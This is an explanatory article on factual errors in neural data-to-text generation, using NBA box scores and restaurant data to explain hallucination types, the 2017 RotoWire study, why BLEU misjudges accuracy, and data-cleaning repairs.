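# Factual errors in neural data-to-text generation, and why they matter in sports, finance and medicine

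## Turning data into text, and what counts as a factual error

Data-to-text generation is the production of prose from structured data such as tables, database records or time series. A program might take the numbers from a weather model, a company's accounts or the readings from a hospital monitor and explain them in a few sentences or paragraphs. In the early 1990s, Environment Canada put one of the first such programs to work writing weather forecasts in English and French. These programs traditionally followed rules written by hand. In the 2010s, researchers began to train neural networks on large collections of data with matching human-written texts. The networks wrote fluently, but they also produced sentences that conflicted with the data or had no basis in it, and a reader without the data had little chance of noticing.

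### One game as data

Much of the research on these errors uses basketball, because every professional game has a box score (a table of team and player statistics) and usually a written report. One example is the Memphis Grizzlies' 102–91 win over the Phoenix Suns on 5 November 2014. A few lines of its box score, which Land of Basketball's *Game Stats* gives in full, can show how the task works.

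| Team | 1st quarter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis Grizzlies (away) | 26 | 20 | 30 | 26 | 102 |
| Phoenix Suns (home) | 27 | 25 | 19 | 20 | 91 |

| Player | Team | Points | Rebounds | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Conley | Grizzlies | 24 | 1 | 11 |
| Marc Gasol | Grizzlies | 18 | 5 | 6 |
| Eric Bledsoe | Suns | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| Isaiah Thomas | Suns | 15 | 1 | 2 |

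Each number in the table above belongs to a record, a single fact with three parts. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, call these parts entity, type and value, as in (Mike Conley, points, 24) or (Suns, third-quarter points, 19). A full game in their data set has 628 records on average, far more than fit in a report of a few hundred words, so whoever writes the report has to choose which facts to include before deciding how to word them.

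A human reporter makes both decisions easily. Arizona Sports' *Poor second half dooms Phoenix Suns against Grizzlies* (2014), a report on this game, focuses on the Suns' six-point halftime lead and the "putrid third quarter" that followed. The table doesn't list the lead, so someone had to calculate it from the first two quarters, in which the Suns scored 27 and 25 points and the Grizzlies 26 and 20. The Grizzlies then won the third quarter 30 to 19, leaving the Suns five points behind. "Putrid" is a fair judgement of those numbers. Good reports are full of small calculations and judgements like these, which is a large part of why errors in them are hard to define.

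### Templates and neural generators

A template system is a hand-built program that fills fixed sentence patterns with values from the data. Wiseman and colleagues built a simple one to compare with their neural networks. It prints an opening sentence about the two teams, one sentence for each of the game's six highest scorers, and a closing sentence about the next games. The player pattern has slots for the name, points, shooting figures and rebounds, so Conley's sentence would be "Mike Conley scored 24 points (9-14 FG, 3-4 3PT, 3-5 FT) to go with 1 rebounds." The brackets show how many field goals, three-pointers and free throws he made and attempted.

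The program writes the ungrammatical "1 rebounds", and its reports would never mention the third quarter, but the 24 is right because the program copies it from the cell. As Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) explain in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, a factual error in a rule-based system is a bug in the code or a mistake in the source data. The 2017 template has such a bug. Its closing sentence always gives one team a home game against the Dallas Mavericks and the other a trip to the Bulls, because the opponents are part of the fixed wording. The sentence is wrong after nearly every game, but anyone who reads the code can see why, and one edit would fix it in every future report.

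An end-to-end neural generator has no patterns and no separate steps. A single network takes in all the records and writes the report one word at a time. At each step it computes

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, s)

which is the probability of each possible next word yₜ, given the words so far and the set of records s. The program adds a probable word to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the network so that, given a box score, the words of the human report on that game get as high a probability as possible. Nobody has to write rules, and the network picks up the idiom of the trade: Wiseman and colleagues note that one of theirs correctly produced "19 percent from deep" for a team's three-point shooting.

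This procedure doesn't compare finished sentences with the table. Each probability depends on both the records and the usual patterns of sports writing, and when these conflict, the model can follow the patterns. In one report printed by Wiseman and colleagues, the Utah Jazz beat the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City, but a few sentences later the Rockets secure the victory "in front of their home crowd". The box score doesn't support that phrase, and the researchers say the model produced it because it was likely wording at that point. Programmers can't prevent such errors by correcting a line of code.

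### Contradiction, invention and omission

Three ways of departing from the data are easy to tell apart on the small table above.

"Mike Conley scored 18 points" is a contradiction: the sentence conflicts with the record, which has 24.

"The Grizzlies have now won five in a row" is an invention. The table has no data on earlier games, so it neither supports nor refutes the sentence.

The sentence "The Grizzlies beat the Suns, and Marc Gasol had 18 points" is true, but as a full report of the game it would have two omissions, the score and the best player.

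The first two have other names in the research literature. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, use "hallucination" for generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. They divide it into intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which nobody can verify from the source. Their basketball example of an intrinsic hallucination is a report that gives the Rockets 18 wins and 4 losses when the table lists 5 losses. Their extrinsic example is a sentence about the team's recent winning streak, which the table doesn't cover. They note that an extrinsic hallucination may be true. The sentence about the Grizzlies above is an example, since Arizona Sports reported that the team was 5–0 after the Phoenix game.

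Whether an omission counts as an error depends on the task. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020) defines semantic fidelity strictly, requiring a text to convey all of the input data and add nothing. This definition suits the short exercises on which researchers often test these systems, such as describing a restaurant from eight attributes in a sentence of about a dozen words, where leaving out an attribute is clearly a failure. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, likewise lists omission with addition and substitution as a basic type of semantic error. The strict definition is impractical for longer reports because, as Thomson and colleagues observe, no 300-word text can convey a thousand data points. They treat whether a report picked the right facts as a matter of content selection, separate from accuracy. Counts of false statements in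 long reports therefore usually exclude omissions.

### Fidelity and real-world accuracy

When a generated text includes a claim that is missing from the input data but happens to be true, whether a checker should mark it as an error depends on the standard used. Fidelity, also called faithfulness, requires the input data to support everything in the text. Real-world accuracy requires everything in the text to be true, whether or not the data contain it. Both standards give the same result for Conley's 18 points. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) uses two test cases to show where the two standards differ.

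In one example, a generated report ends by saying that the Suns will play the Boston Celtics away in their next game, though the system had no data on that game. If the Suns did play in Boston next, the sentence would be accurate about the real world "by almost sheer luck", but it would still be a fidelity error because the input data didn't support it.

Suppose the data mark a game as a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but do not name the venue, and the report places the game in Memphis. This is always an error of fidelity to the data, but it is an error of real-world accuracy only if the game was played elsewhere, which is rare. On 18 January 2026, for example, the Grizzlies were officially the home team when they beat the Orlando Magic in London, according to Sky Sports' *NBA London* (2026).

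Thomson and Reiter prefer real-world accuracy, mainly because they think it is closer to what users want. Their later paper with Sundararajan argues that much of what a written summary adds to a table or graph is inference that is very likely but not certain, and that counting all such inferences as errors would push developers towards reports that only repeat the data. Medical writers might hedge such an inference with "probably", but sports writers rarely do. Real-world accuracy is also easier to check. An annotator who follows basketball can look up the game on a familiar website, without having to establish whether each true statement also appears in the system's input. That input may be impossible to determine anyway, since some systems draw on databases, free-text reports and the internet.

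The argument for fidelity is that a system can be right by guessing. The Suns have 29 possible opponents, so a system with no schedule will name the wrong one most nights. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, found that three neural systems with no data on upcoming games still named an opponent and a day, and were usually wrong. When such a guess happens to be right, the sentence counts as correct under real-world accuracy, even though the system has the same fault. Fidelity is therefore more informative for someone deciding whether to trust the system next week. Ji and colleagues also caution that material nobody can verify from the source carries a higher risk of being false. Even Thomson and Reiter, in their 2021 paper, expect a data-to-text system to avoid sentences for which it has no data.

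The two test cases seem to lead to opposite conclusions because they differ in how strongly the data point to the statement, which neither standard measures. "Home game" makes Memphis very probable, but nothing in the box score makes Boston more probable than Denver. A stricter fidelity rule would reject both statements and a pure accuracy rule might accept both, so a count of errors means little unless the reader knows which rule the counters followed. An automatic checker that compares a text only with its input table measures fidelity, while a person who checks the text against a sports website measures real-world accuracy.

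### Six kinds of error in one paragraph

Thomson and Reiter have three people mark up each report, sorting errors into six categories: incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word, context error, not checkable, and other. They had tried finer linguistic labels such as "incorrect referring expression", but some of the annotators struggled with them. To illustrate the scheme, they combined fragments of several systems' output, with some manual edits, into a short report on the Grizzlies and Suns game. The report correctly gives the final score, the Suns' 3–2 record, and the points for Gasol and Thomas, but twelve other things in it are marked as errors.

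| Words in the report | Category | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Grizzlies' record of 5-"2" | Number | 5-0 |
| "Monday" | Name | Wednesday |
| "Talking Stick Resort Arena" | Name | US Airways Center |
| a "strong" first half for the Grizzlies | Word | They did not play well in it |
| "out-scored" the Suns in that half | Word | The Suns scored more |
| "59" | Number | 46 |
| "42" | Number | 52 |
| Gasol "leading" the Grizzlies | Word | Conley led, with 24 points |
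| "Isaiah Thomas added" 15 points | Context | Thomas played for the Suns |
| "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | Not checkable | None given |
| next game "on the road" | Word | At home |
| "Boston Celtics" | Name | Sacramento Kings |

The number category covers both figures and spelled-out numbers. Some wrong numbers are copying errors, as when a player's 10 points become 20. Getting a halftime score such as 46–52 right requires adding the points from the first two quarters, because the data these systems received gave points for each quarter and for the whole game but not for the half.

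Names include people, places, organisations and days of the week. The Suns' arena took the name Talking Stick Resort Arena in October 2015, eleven months after this game. The name is therefore right for many Suns home games but wrong for this one, just as "in Memphis" is right for nearly every Grizzlies home game but wrong here.

Some word errors are clear-cut and others are debatable. "Out-scored" has a definite meaning, and so does "double-double", which basketball writers use when a player reaches ten or more in exactly two of points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks. Conley had one in this game, with 24 points and 11 assists. "Strong" has no such definition, and "led" can be ambiguous. If one player has 25 points and nothing else while a teammate has 22 points, 10 rebounds and 10 assists, fans could argue about who led the team. Thomson and Reiter's annotators even disagreed about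 "frontcourt", which means two players to some people and three to others.

Annotators use the label "not checkable" for statements that nobody can verify, such as what a player was worried about, and for those that would take too long to verify. Checking Thomas's average up to a particular date would take too long because the usual sources list statistics per game and per season. Such statements could be true, but Thomson and colleagues report that in neural output they have almost always proved false, probably because the systems lack the data to make them. "Other" is a last resort, and the annotators had to be discouraged from overusing it. It covers nonsense, such as a generated sentence that credits the Suns with "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a 118-0 record.

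The remaining claim, that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points, matches the box score. But the previous sentence is about Marc Gasol leading the Grizzlies, so the word "added" makes a reader credit Thomas's points to Memphis, when he was playing for Phoenix. The statement is literally true but misleading. Thomson and colleagues insist that errors like this belong in any assessment of accuracy. A checker that looks for a record matching each fact in the text would pass the sentence.

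## The 2017 basketball study that exposed the problem

In the mid-2010s, neural data-to-text systems seemed to work well. Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015), in *What to talk about and how?*, trained the same kind of network on two standard data sets. WeatherGov pairs weather data for a place in the United States with a short forecast. RoboCup pairs events from robot football matches with one-line commentary, such as "purple3 made a bad pass that was picked off by pink9". On WeatherGov the network scored 61.0 on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100, compared with 38.4 for the best earlier system. On RoboCup, with only about 1,000 training examples, it scored 25.3, just above the previous best of 24.9.

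### What BLEU measures

BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation, measures how far a generated text overlaps with a reference text. A program takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the generated text and works out what share of them also occur in the reference. The score combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄, with a penalty for texts shorter than the reference:

BLEU = 100 × penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

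If the reference is "The Grizzlies beat the Suns by 11 points on Wednesday" and a system writes "The Suns beat the Grizzlies by 11 points on Wednesday", all ten single words match, as do 7 of the 9 pairs, 3 of the 8 triples and 2 of the 7 runs of four. The false sentence scores 54. The true sentence "Memphis won by 11 on Wednesday, beating Phoenix" scores 0 because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which makes scores of exactly 0 rare, but the calculation never compares a sentence with the data.

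Mei and colleagues also reported a more lenient version of BLEU from earlier work, which ignores differences of up to five between numbers. "Low around 58" then matches "low around 60", and their WeatherGov score rises to 70.4. That tolerance may be sensible for temperatures, but in a basketball report it would treat 97–91 as the same score as 102–91.

Reiter (2017), in *You Need to Understand your Corpora! The Weathergov Example*, argued that a rule-based program had probably written most of the forecasts, perhaps with some human editing. Percy Liang, who had collected the data, agreed with Reiter that this was likely. If so, the networks had learned to imitate hand-written rules, and their high scores are weak evidence that they could learn from human writers.

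### The RotoWire data

Wiseman and colleagues at Harvard doubted that success on such short texts would carry over to whole documents. They collected 4,853 professional reports on NBA games played between January 2014 and March 2017 from RotoWire, a website for fantasy basketball. Fantasy players pick imaginary teams of real athletes and score points from the athletes' statistics, so RotoWire's writers focus on numbers in the box score. The researchers used 3,398 reports for training, 727 for development (comparing versions of a system) and 728 for the final test. They also collected 10,903 fan-written reports from the SBNation sites.

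| Data set | Different words | Words per text | Types of record | Records per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup | 409 | 5.7 | 4 | 2.2 |
| WeatherGov | 394 | 28.7 | 10 | 191 |
| RotoWire | 11,300 | 337 | 39 | 628 |
| SBNation | 68,600 | 805 | 39 | 628 |

The fan reports proved too hard for the networks, presumably because fans often write about things that are not in the statistics. The best network reached a BLEU score of 1.78 on them, so the main results come from RotoWire.

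Other researchers later found faults in RotoWire itself. *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) noted that some games have two reports, sometimes with one in the training data and the other in the test or development data. A network could therefore be trained on a test game's box score, which would tend to inflate the neural systems' results. The 2019 researchers collected the reports again and obtained 3,752 pairs of box scores and reports.

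Some of the tables were also wrong. The researchers' notes on the data, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, record a January 2018 correction to games in which the two teams' names were swapped in the team statistics. The error did not affect player statistics. The 2017 paper's illustration seems to have the same fault. Its table lists 103 points for the Miami Heat and 95 for the Atlanta Hawks, but in the human report beside it the Hawks win 103–95. The teams' shooting, rebound and assist figures are also swapped.

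### How the network reads the table

The network first turns each record into a vector, a list of 600 numbers, which it computes from the record's entity, type and value and a marker for the home or away team. A decoder then writes the report. It is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes a sequence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it in another vector. Large language models have since replaced LSTMs in this field. In *Input Matters* (2025), language models wrote basketball reports of 450 to 500 words from complete logs of every play, which were up to 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

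Before each word, the decoder works out how relevant every record is. This step is known as attention. The program multiplies the summary vector hₜ by each record vector rⱼ, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then converts the 628 results into weights that sum to one:

αₜⱼ = exp(hₜ · rⱼ) / Σₖ exp(hₜ · rₖ)

The decoder averages the record vectors using these weights, and the average helps determine the probability of each possible next word. After "Mike Conley scored", a well-trained network should give most of the weight to (Mike Conley, points, 24). If it divides the weight between Conley's points and Marc Gasol's, the average mixes the two, and the next word may be either player's total or a different number.

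### Two ways of copying

Copy mechanisms let a network take a word straight from the input instead of generating it from its general vocabulary. A variable zₜ is 1 if the network copies the word at step t and 0 if it generates the word. Wiseman and colleagues allowed copying only from the value part of a record, such as the 24 in the record of Conley's points, and compared two versions of the mechanism.

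Joint copying follows *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2016), whose CopyNet system mixes a copy mode with a generate mode. The network gives every vocabulary word a generation score, gen, and every value in the table a copy score, copy. It then divides by the total of all the scores:

p(yₜ) = [gen(yₜ) + copy(yₜ)] / [sum of all gen scores + sum of all copy scores]

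The copy score is zero for any word that is not a value in the table.

Conditional copying splits the calculation into two stages. The network first computes the probability of copying at all, and then computes separate probabilities for copied and generated words:

p(yₜ) = p(zₜ = 1) × p_copy(yₜ) + p(zₜ = 0) × p_gen(yₜ)

Here p_copy adds up to one over the records alone. Suppose that after "Mike Conley scored" the probability of copying is 0.9, and that the network assigns 0.7 of the copy probability to Conley's 24 and 0.2 to Gasol's 18. Copying then gives "24" a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Training can improve the choice of record only by moving probability from other records, such as Gasol's, to Conley's. In the joint version, the probabilities of the records and the vocabulary words add up to one together, so training can also raise the probability of the 24 by lowering that of words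 such as "a" and "just", while the 18 remains almost as likely as the 24.

To train the conditional version, the researchers had to decide which words in the human reports to treat as copies. They counted a word as copied if it matched a value for a player or team named in the same sentence. When several records matched, they added the probabilities of copying from each, so if a player had 4 points and 4 rebounds, the network got credit for a 4 copied from either record. In both versions, copying guarantees only that a number is somewhere in the table, so the network can still attach it to the wrong player, team or statistic.

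Wiseman and colleagues also tried a reconstruction loss, a penalty that applies only in training. A small network takes the decoder's internal states over up to 100 words and predicts three records from them. The penalty shrinks as each prediction gets closer to a real record in the table, which pushes the decoder to retain information about the data while it writes. One variant adds a term that favours similar predictions.

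### Checking a report by extracting its facts

To test the results, the researchers built a program that extracts records from text. It pairs each name with each number in the same sentence, and six small neural networks together predict which type of record the pair expresses, if any. From "Mike Conley scored 24 points" it should extract (Mike Conley, points, 24). On reports held back from training, the program was more than 90% accurate and recovered about 60% of the facts that the records supported.

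Relation generation precision is the share of distinct facts extracted from a generated report that match a record in the data. If the program extracts ten distinct facts and seven are in the box score, the precision is 70%.

Content selection compares the facts extracted from the generated report with those in the human report on the same game. Precision is the share of the generated report's facts that also appear in the human report, and recall is the share of the human report's facts that also appear in the generated one.

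Content ordering compares the order of the facts in the two reports. The score depends on how many insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring facts would turn one sequence into the other, and identical sequences score 100.

Only relation generation precision measures whether the facts are right. It cannot detect false statements that contain no numbers, and later hand checks found many errors it had missed.

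### Results on the test games

The template system in the comparison prints a sentence for each of the six top scorers. The "+ variant" row adds the term that favours similar predictions. All figures are percentages except the number of facts and the BLEU score.

| System | Relation generation precision | Matching facts per report | Content selection precision | Content selection recall | Content ordering | BLEU |
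|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.3 | 49.6 | 18.5 | 64.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Joint copy + reconstruction | 61.2 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| Joint copy + reconstruction + variant | 60.3 | 9.2 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Conditional copy | 71.8 | 12.8 | 22.2 | 27.2 | 8.7 | 14.5 |

BLEU ranked the systems in the wrong order for accuracy. Conditional copy scored more than twice as high as the template, although 28% of the facts extracted from its reports matched no record, against under 1% for the template. That is about five unsupported facts in each conditional copy report. The template scored low because it repeats one sentence pattern six times, which no sports writer does. It does read less like a human report, but a researcher who compared only BLEU scores would have chosen the system that gets more facts wrong.

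Among the neural systems, the most accurate one also had the highest BLEU score. But BLEU failed when comparing systems that write in very different styles, as a publisher must do when choosing between a template and a neural network. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) examined 284 correlations between BLEU and other evaluations in 34 papers and found that the evidence didn't support using BLEU outside machine translation or for judging individual texts.

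Perplexity was no better as a guide to factual accuracy. It measures how well a network predicts the words of human reports, and lower values are better. On the development games, joint copying without reconstruction had a perplexity of 7.46 and conditional copying had 7.44, so the two networks were almost equally good at the task they were trained for. But their relation generation precision, which measures how often they got the facts right, was 47% and 71%.

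The template's 99.3% overstates its accuracy, because its fixed closing sentence about the next games is nearly always false but contains no number for the program to extract. Human reports scored 91.8% on the development games, though professional writers are unlikely to have got one fact in twelve wrong. The extraction program makes mistakes, and it could mistake figures that writers use but the data doesn't include, such as points scored close to the basket, for something else. Tables with the teams reversed would also lower the score of a correct report.

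The template wrote much weaker reports. It included nearly two-thirds of the facts that the human reporter had chosen, but among so many others that its content selection precision was the lowest of the four. The networks included only about a quarter of the reporter's facts. Wiseman and colleagues concluded that the networks wrote fluently but still fell far short of human-level reports.

### What human raters found

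Wiseman and colleagues also hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Raters saw the statistics for a game and a sentence from a report on the game, and counted how many facts in the sentence the statistics supported and how many they contradicted. The test covered 20 games, with 20 generated sentences for each.

Sentences by human writers had 0.70 contradicted facts on average, while those by the neural systems had between 1.16 and 2.31. Joint copying had the most. Adding the reconstruction loss reduced its average to 1.83, and adding the extra term as well reduced it to 1.16. Conditional copying averaged 1.48, but it also had the most supported facts, with 3.05 per sentence against 2.04 for the human writers. Its sentences had about one contradicted fact for every two supported ones.

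The figure for the human writers is suspiciously high. Raters may have misread the table or marked facts that it didn't cover, and some of the tables may have been wrong, so the comparison between systems is more informative than the absolute numbers. The difference from human writing was statistically significant for every neural system except the one that averaged 1.16. In a separate test, raters scored how natural the order of the facts was from 1 to 7. Human reports averaged 5.19 and the neural systems between 3.90 and 4.43, but with only 30 reports the differences weren't significant.

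### The Jazz and Rockets report

The paper prints the opening of one report by its most accurate network, the conditional copy system. The figures identify the game as Houston's 117–91 home win over Utah on 15 April 2015. The table below combines the box score from Land of Basketball with the teams' season win–loss records from UPI (2015).

| Team | Season record | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | Final score | Field goals | Three-pointers | Rebounds |
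|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Jazz | 38–44 | 20 | 15 | 91 | 38% | 19% | 44 |
| Houston Rockets | 56–26 | 31 | 34 | 117 | 54% | 43% | 49 |

In the opening of the generated report, the Jazz beat the Rockets 117–91 in Salt Lake City. The score is right, but the Rockets won, and the game was at the Toyota Center in Houston, according to Basketball Reference's *Utah Jazz at Houston Rockets Plus/Minus, April 15, 2015*.

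The report gives both teams a record of 38–26, which combines Utah's wins with Houston's losses. Both numbers come from the table, so copying worked as designed and still produced two false records. They also add up to 64 games, but each team had just completed an 82-game season.

The report then says the Jazz started quickly and won the first quarter 31–15. In fact, Houston scored the 31, and 15 was Utah's total in the second quarter. Houston never trailed, according to Fox Sports' *Rockets, Harden beat Jazz, move to No. 2 seed after Spurs loss* (2015). The next sentence of the report gets all four shooting percentages right, but they show the Rockets shooting far better than the Jazz, which is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that Houston lost by 26 points.

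Next, the Rockets "out-rebound the Rockets 49–49". Houston's 49 is correct, but the opponent should be the Jazz, with 44. The network repeated the team and the number, which makes the claim impossible whatever the box score contains. The generated report adds that this advantage helped the Rockets to win "in front of their home crowd", a phrase the box score does not support.

Houston did win at home, so the phrase fits the real game. It may not have been a pure guess, since the network received a home-or-away marker with each record. But the phrase contradicts the report's first sentence, and a reader couldn't tell which to believe.

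The last part of the extract names Derrick Favors and James Harden as the leaders of the Jazz, but Harden played for Houston. It correctly reports that Favors made two of his six shots and none of his three-pointers, then credits him with a game-high 15 points. He scored 4, all from those two field goals, and the game high was Harden's 16. The report also gives Favors four rebounds, which is correct, and four assists, when he had one.

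The reversed team names in the 2017 data could explain some of these errors. If this game was affected, the table would have shown the Jazz as 117–91 winners, and the report's opening score would match the faulty data. But the table would then also have listed the 54% shooting under the Jazz, so the report would have the shooting wrong instead. The season records, the rebounds and the points for Favors are wrong either way.

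The false claim of four assists lowers relation generation precision because the program can extract the player, the number and the type of statistic and find no matching record. The program extracts nothing from the claim that Harden led the Jazz or from the mention of the home crowd, so neither affects the score.

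## Why neural generators misstated data, and the repairs tried from 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers traced errors like those in the Jazz and Rockets report partly to the human-written texts that the networks learned from and partly to how the networks handle names and numbers. They tried repairs for most of the causes they proposed, and whether a repair worked is often the best evidence of whether the cause is real.

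### Reports that contain more than the table

A sports reporter knows facts that aren't in the box score, such as who was injured and whom each team plays next. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that about 40% of the content of the RotoWire reports matches no record in the table. Researchers use the term source-reference divergence when a reference text contains facts absent from its data. Wang sorted the unsupported statements in 30 reports into five kinds.

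| Kind of statement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| History | A player's career high | 43.9% |
| Schedule | The next game | 21.0% |
| Events during the game | A winning shot with one second left | 14.7% |
| Judgement | One player carried the team | 14.7% |
| Combined statistics | Two stars' points added together | 5.7% |

The human report on Houston's 108–96 win over Denver, for example, says that Houston has won "6 of their last 7" games. The table gives the team's season record, 18–5, but not the order of its wins and losses. Training still rewards the network for matching this part of the report. The network can learn from such sentences only that they are common in sports reports and which numbers they usually contain. It then writes similar sentences about new games, with plausible numbers.

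Divergence also distorts the scores. An invented winning streak can raise BLEU if it shares words with the human report, and it does not lower relation generation precision because the extraction program finds no record in it.

*Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020), which tested another network on RotoWire, similarly attributes the network's remaining mistakes to background knowledge missing from the input, such as a team's previous results. Missing knowledge explains invented facts well, but it doesn't explain the two false 38–26 records in the Jazz and Rockets report, because the table had the correct figures for both teams.

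### Careless descriptions of restaurants

Short texts can have the same problem. The E2E data set, collected for a competition between data-to-text systems, pairs lists of restaurant attributes with descriptions by crowd workers, about eight for each list. One list describes Cotto, a riverside coffee shop near the Portland Arms that serves English food for less than £20 and has a low customer rating. One worker wrote that Cotto was in the city centre and left out the price. Another left out the food and the area.

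According to Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, up to 40% of the data contains added or missing information. They also measured the mismatch attribute by attribute, with a slot error rate (a slot is one attribute in the list):

slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong slots) / all slots

The description that wrongly places Cotto in the city centre has one wrong slot and one missing slot out of seven, an error rate of 29%. Across all the training pairs the rate was 17.7%. This is well below the 40% of texts that contain errors, because a text with one faulty slot counts as a bad text even though most of its slots are correct.

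Most of the systems in the competition wrote descriptions that didn't match their input, even though having eight descriptions of each restaurant should help a network ignore the occasional mistake.

### Familiar wording that outweighs the data

Sometimes the table has the right number, but the network writes another that fits the sentence better. In one game, the Los Angeles Lakers made 24% of their three-point shots and the Utah Jazz made 30%. A generated report called the Lakers "the superior shooters in this game" and gave both teams 30%. Puduppully and Lapata, who built the system, think the network copied the Jazz's 30 because it gave higher figures more probability than 24 at that point (*Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, 2021).

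Wang quotes a sentence from a different system, apparently about the same game. It gives both figures correctly but says the Jazz made "just 30 percent", although that was better than the Lakers' 24 percent. Both systems' sentences start by calling the Lakers superior, and the rest of each is more consistent with that opening than with the table.

Wang found that one network, trained on shortened reports, almost always gave the score and then called one team the superior shooters. Still, Puduppully and Lapata give an example but no count, so their work doesn't show what share of wrong numbers comes from such habitual phrasing.

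### Numbers that the table doesn't contain

Some facts in a report must be calculated. In *Enhancing factualness and controllability of Data-to-Text Generation via data Views and constraints*, Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues (2023) use the Oklahoma City Thunder's win in Miami on 1 February 2019 as an example.

| Team | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | First half | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City Thunder | 31 | 41 | 72 | 118 |
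| Miami Heat | 24 | 29 | 53 | 102 |

A reporter might write that the Thunder outscored the Heat 72–53 in the first half. The RotoWire tables have no half-time scores, so someone has to add the scores from the first two quarters, 31 and 41 for the Thunder and 24 and 29 for the Heat. In a template system, a programmer writes that addition once.

A network like those of 2017 has no step that adds numbers. It can copy a value from the table, but the Thunder's team scores there are 31, 41 and 118, not the half-time total of 72. It can also generate a number from its general vocabulary, but 72 is only one of many numbers common in half-time sentences, such as 59 and 65. Attention can put weight on both quarter scores at once, but the network then averages their vectors, and that average doesn't represent the sum of the scores. A network might learn some sums from enough examples, but the RotoWire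 collection is small. Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues conclude that the neural models then in use couldn't do the arithmetic these sentences need.

Wang prints a self-contradictory generated report on a game between the Cleveland Cavaliers and the Philadelphia 76ers. In one sentence the 76ers cut Cleveland's lead to two points by half-time, and in the next Cleveland has built a nine-point lead by half-time.

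Comparisons cause similar errors. Another report says that Dirk Nowitzki led the Dallas Mavericks in scoring with 22 points, then credits his teammate JJ Barea with 32. Finding the leader requires comparing all the players' totals. Relation generation precision misses this error, as it missed the claim that Harden led the Jazz.

### Cutting unsupported sentences from the training reports

Wang addressed divergence by removing unsupported sentences before training. Pattern-matching rules linked the numbers in each report to records in the table. A run of sentences about one player or team stayed if at least one of its numbers had a match. Wang estimated that 98% of the links were right and that they covered 95% of the facts the table supports. The filtering cut the average report from 334 words to 206.

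Wang then trained three existing networks on the shortened reports and tested them on the original games. The first was the 2017 conditional copy network. The second was a planning network, which selects the records to mention before it writes. The third was an entity memory network, which keeps a vector for each player and team and updates it while writing the report. The precision columns below give relation generation precision.

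| Network | Precision, full reports | Precision, shortened reports | BLEU, full reports | BLEU, shortened reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional copy | 74.8% | 79.9% | 14.19 | 8.68 |
| Planning | 87.5% | 91.5% | 16.50 | 10.25 |
| Entity memory | 91.9% | 93.1% | 16.12 | 10.17 |

(Conditional copy scores 74.8% here and not the 71.8% of the 2017 paper because researchers had since corrected the data and the scoring program.)

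All three networks became more accurate, and since only the training texts had changed, this is good evidence that divergence causes errors. But the gains were modest, and BLEU fell by more than a third. Most of that fall came from BLEU's penalty for short texts, because the networks no longer wrote the sentences on history and schedules that the test reports still contained. Readers would also miss some of that material, since game reports normally cover team form and injuries. Wang mentions adding all the missing data to the table instead, but leaves that to others.

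Wang added some missing numbers to the data, using ordinary code to calculate the points for each half, the margins between the teams, and the totals for starters and substitutes. The enlarged data set also included games from 2017 to 2019. The planning network reached 94.2% precision on this data. Precision rose to 95.7% with a further training task, which required the network to pick the table cell where each number it wrote belonged, using only the row and column names.

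These figures make the reports look better than they were. Wang read the output for 30 games and found a wrong claim in 8.9% of the best network's sentences and in 11.8% of the sentences from the version without the extra task. The report with two half-time leads came from that version, so having the half-time margin in the table didn't guarantee that the network would use it.

### Correcting the restaurant data

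Dušek and colleagues corrected the attribute lists rather than the restaurant descriptions. A script searched each description for phrases that express an attribute and changed the list to match. For the description that put Cotto in the wrong area, the script deleted the price from the list and changed the area to the city centre.

They trained a standard network with attention on the old and new pairs. They also tested it with a reranker, which estimates the slot error rate of several candidate descriptions and picks the one with the lowest. The table gives slot error rates on the original test set, averaged over five training runs.

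| Training data | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only added information corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% |
| Only missing information corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Both corrected | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Cleaning the training data reduced errors more than adding the reranker did. It also hardly affected the wording, and BLEU for the system with the reranker fell only from 66.41 to 66.24. The researchers read 100 descriptions from each version of this system and found 22 missing attributes after training on the original data and none after training on the clean data.

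Nearly all the errors were omissions, which made up 15.77 of the 15.94 points in the top row. The basketball networks, in contrast, became known for false statements. The difference may come from the training texts. Networks may learn to skip attributes from restaurant descriptions that leave some out, and to make up facts from game reports full of outside knowledge.

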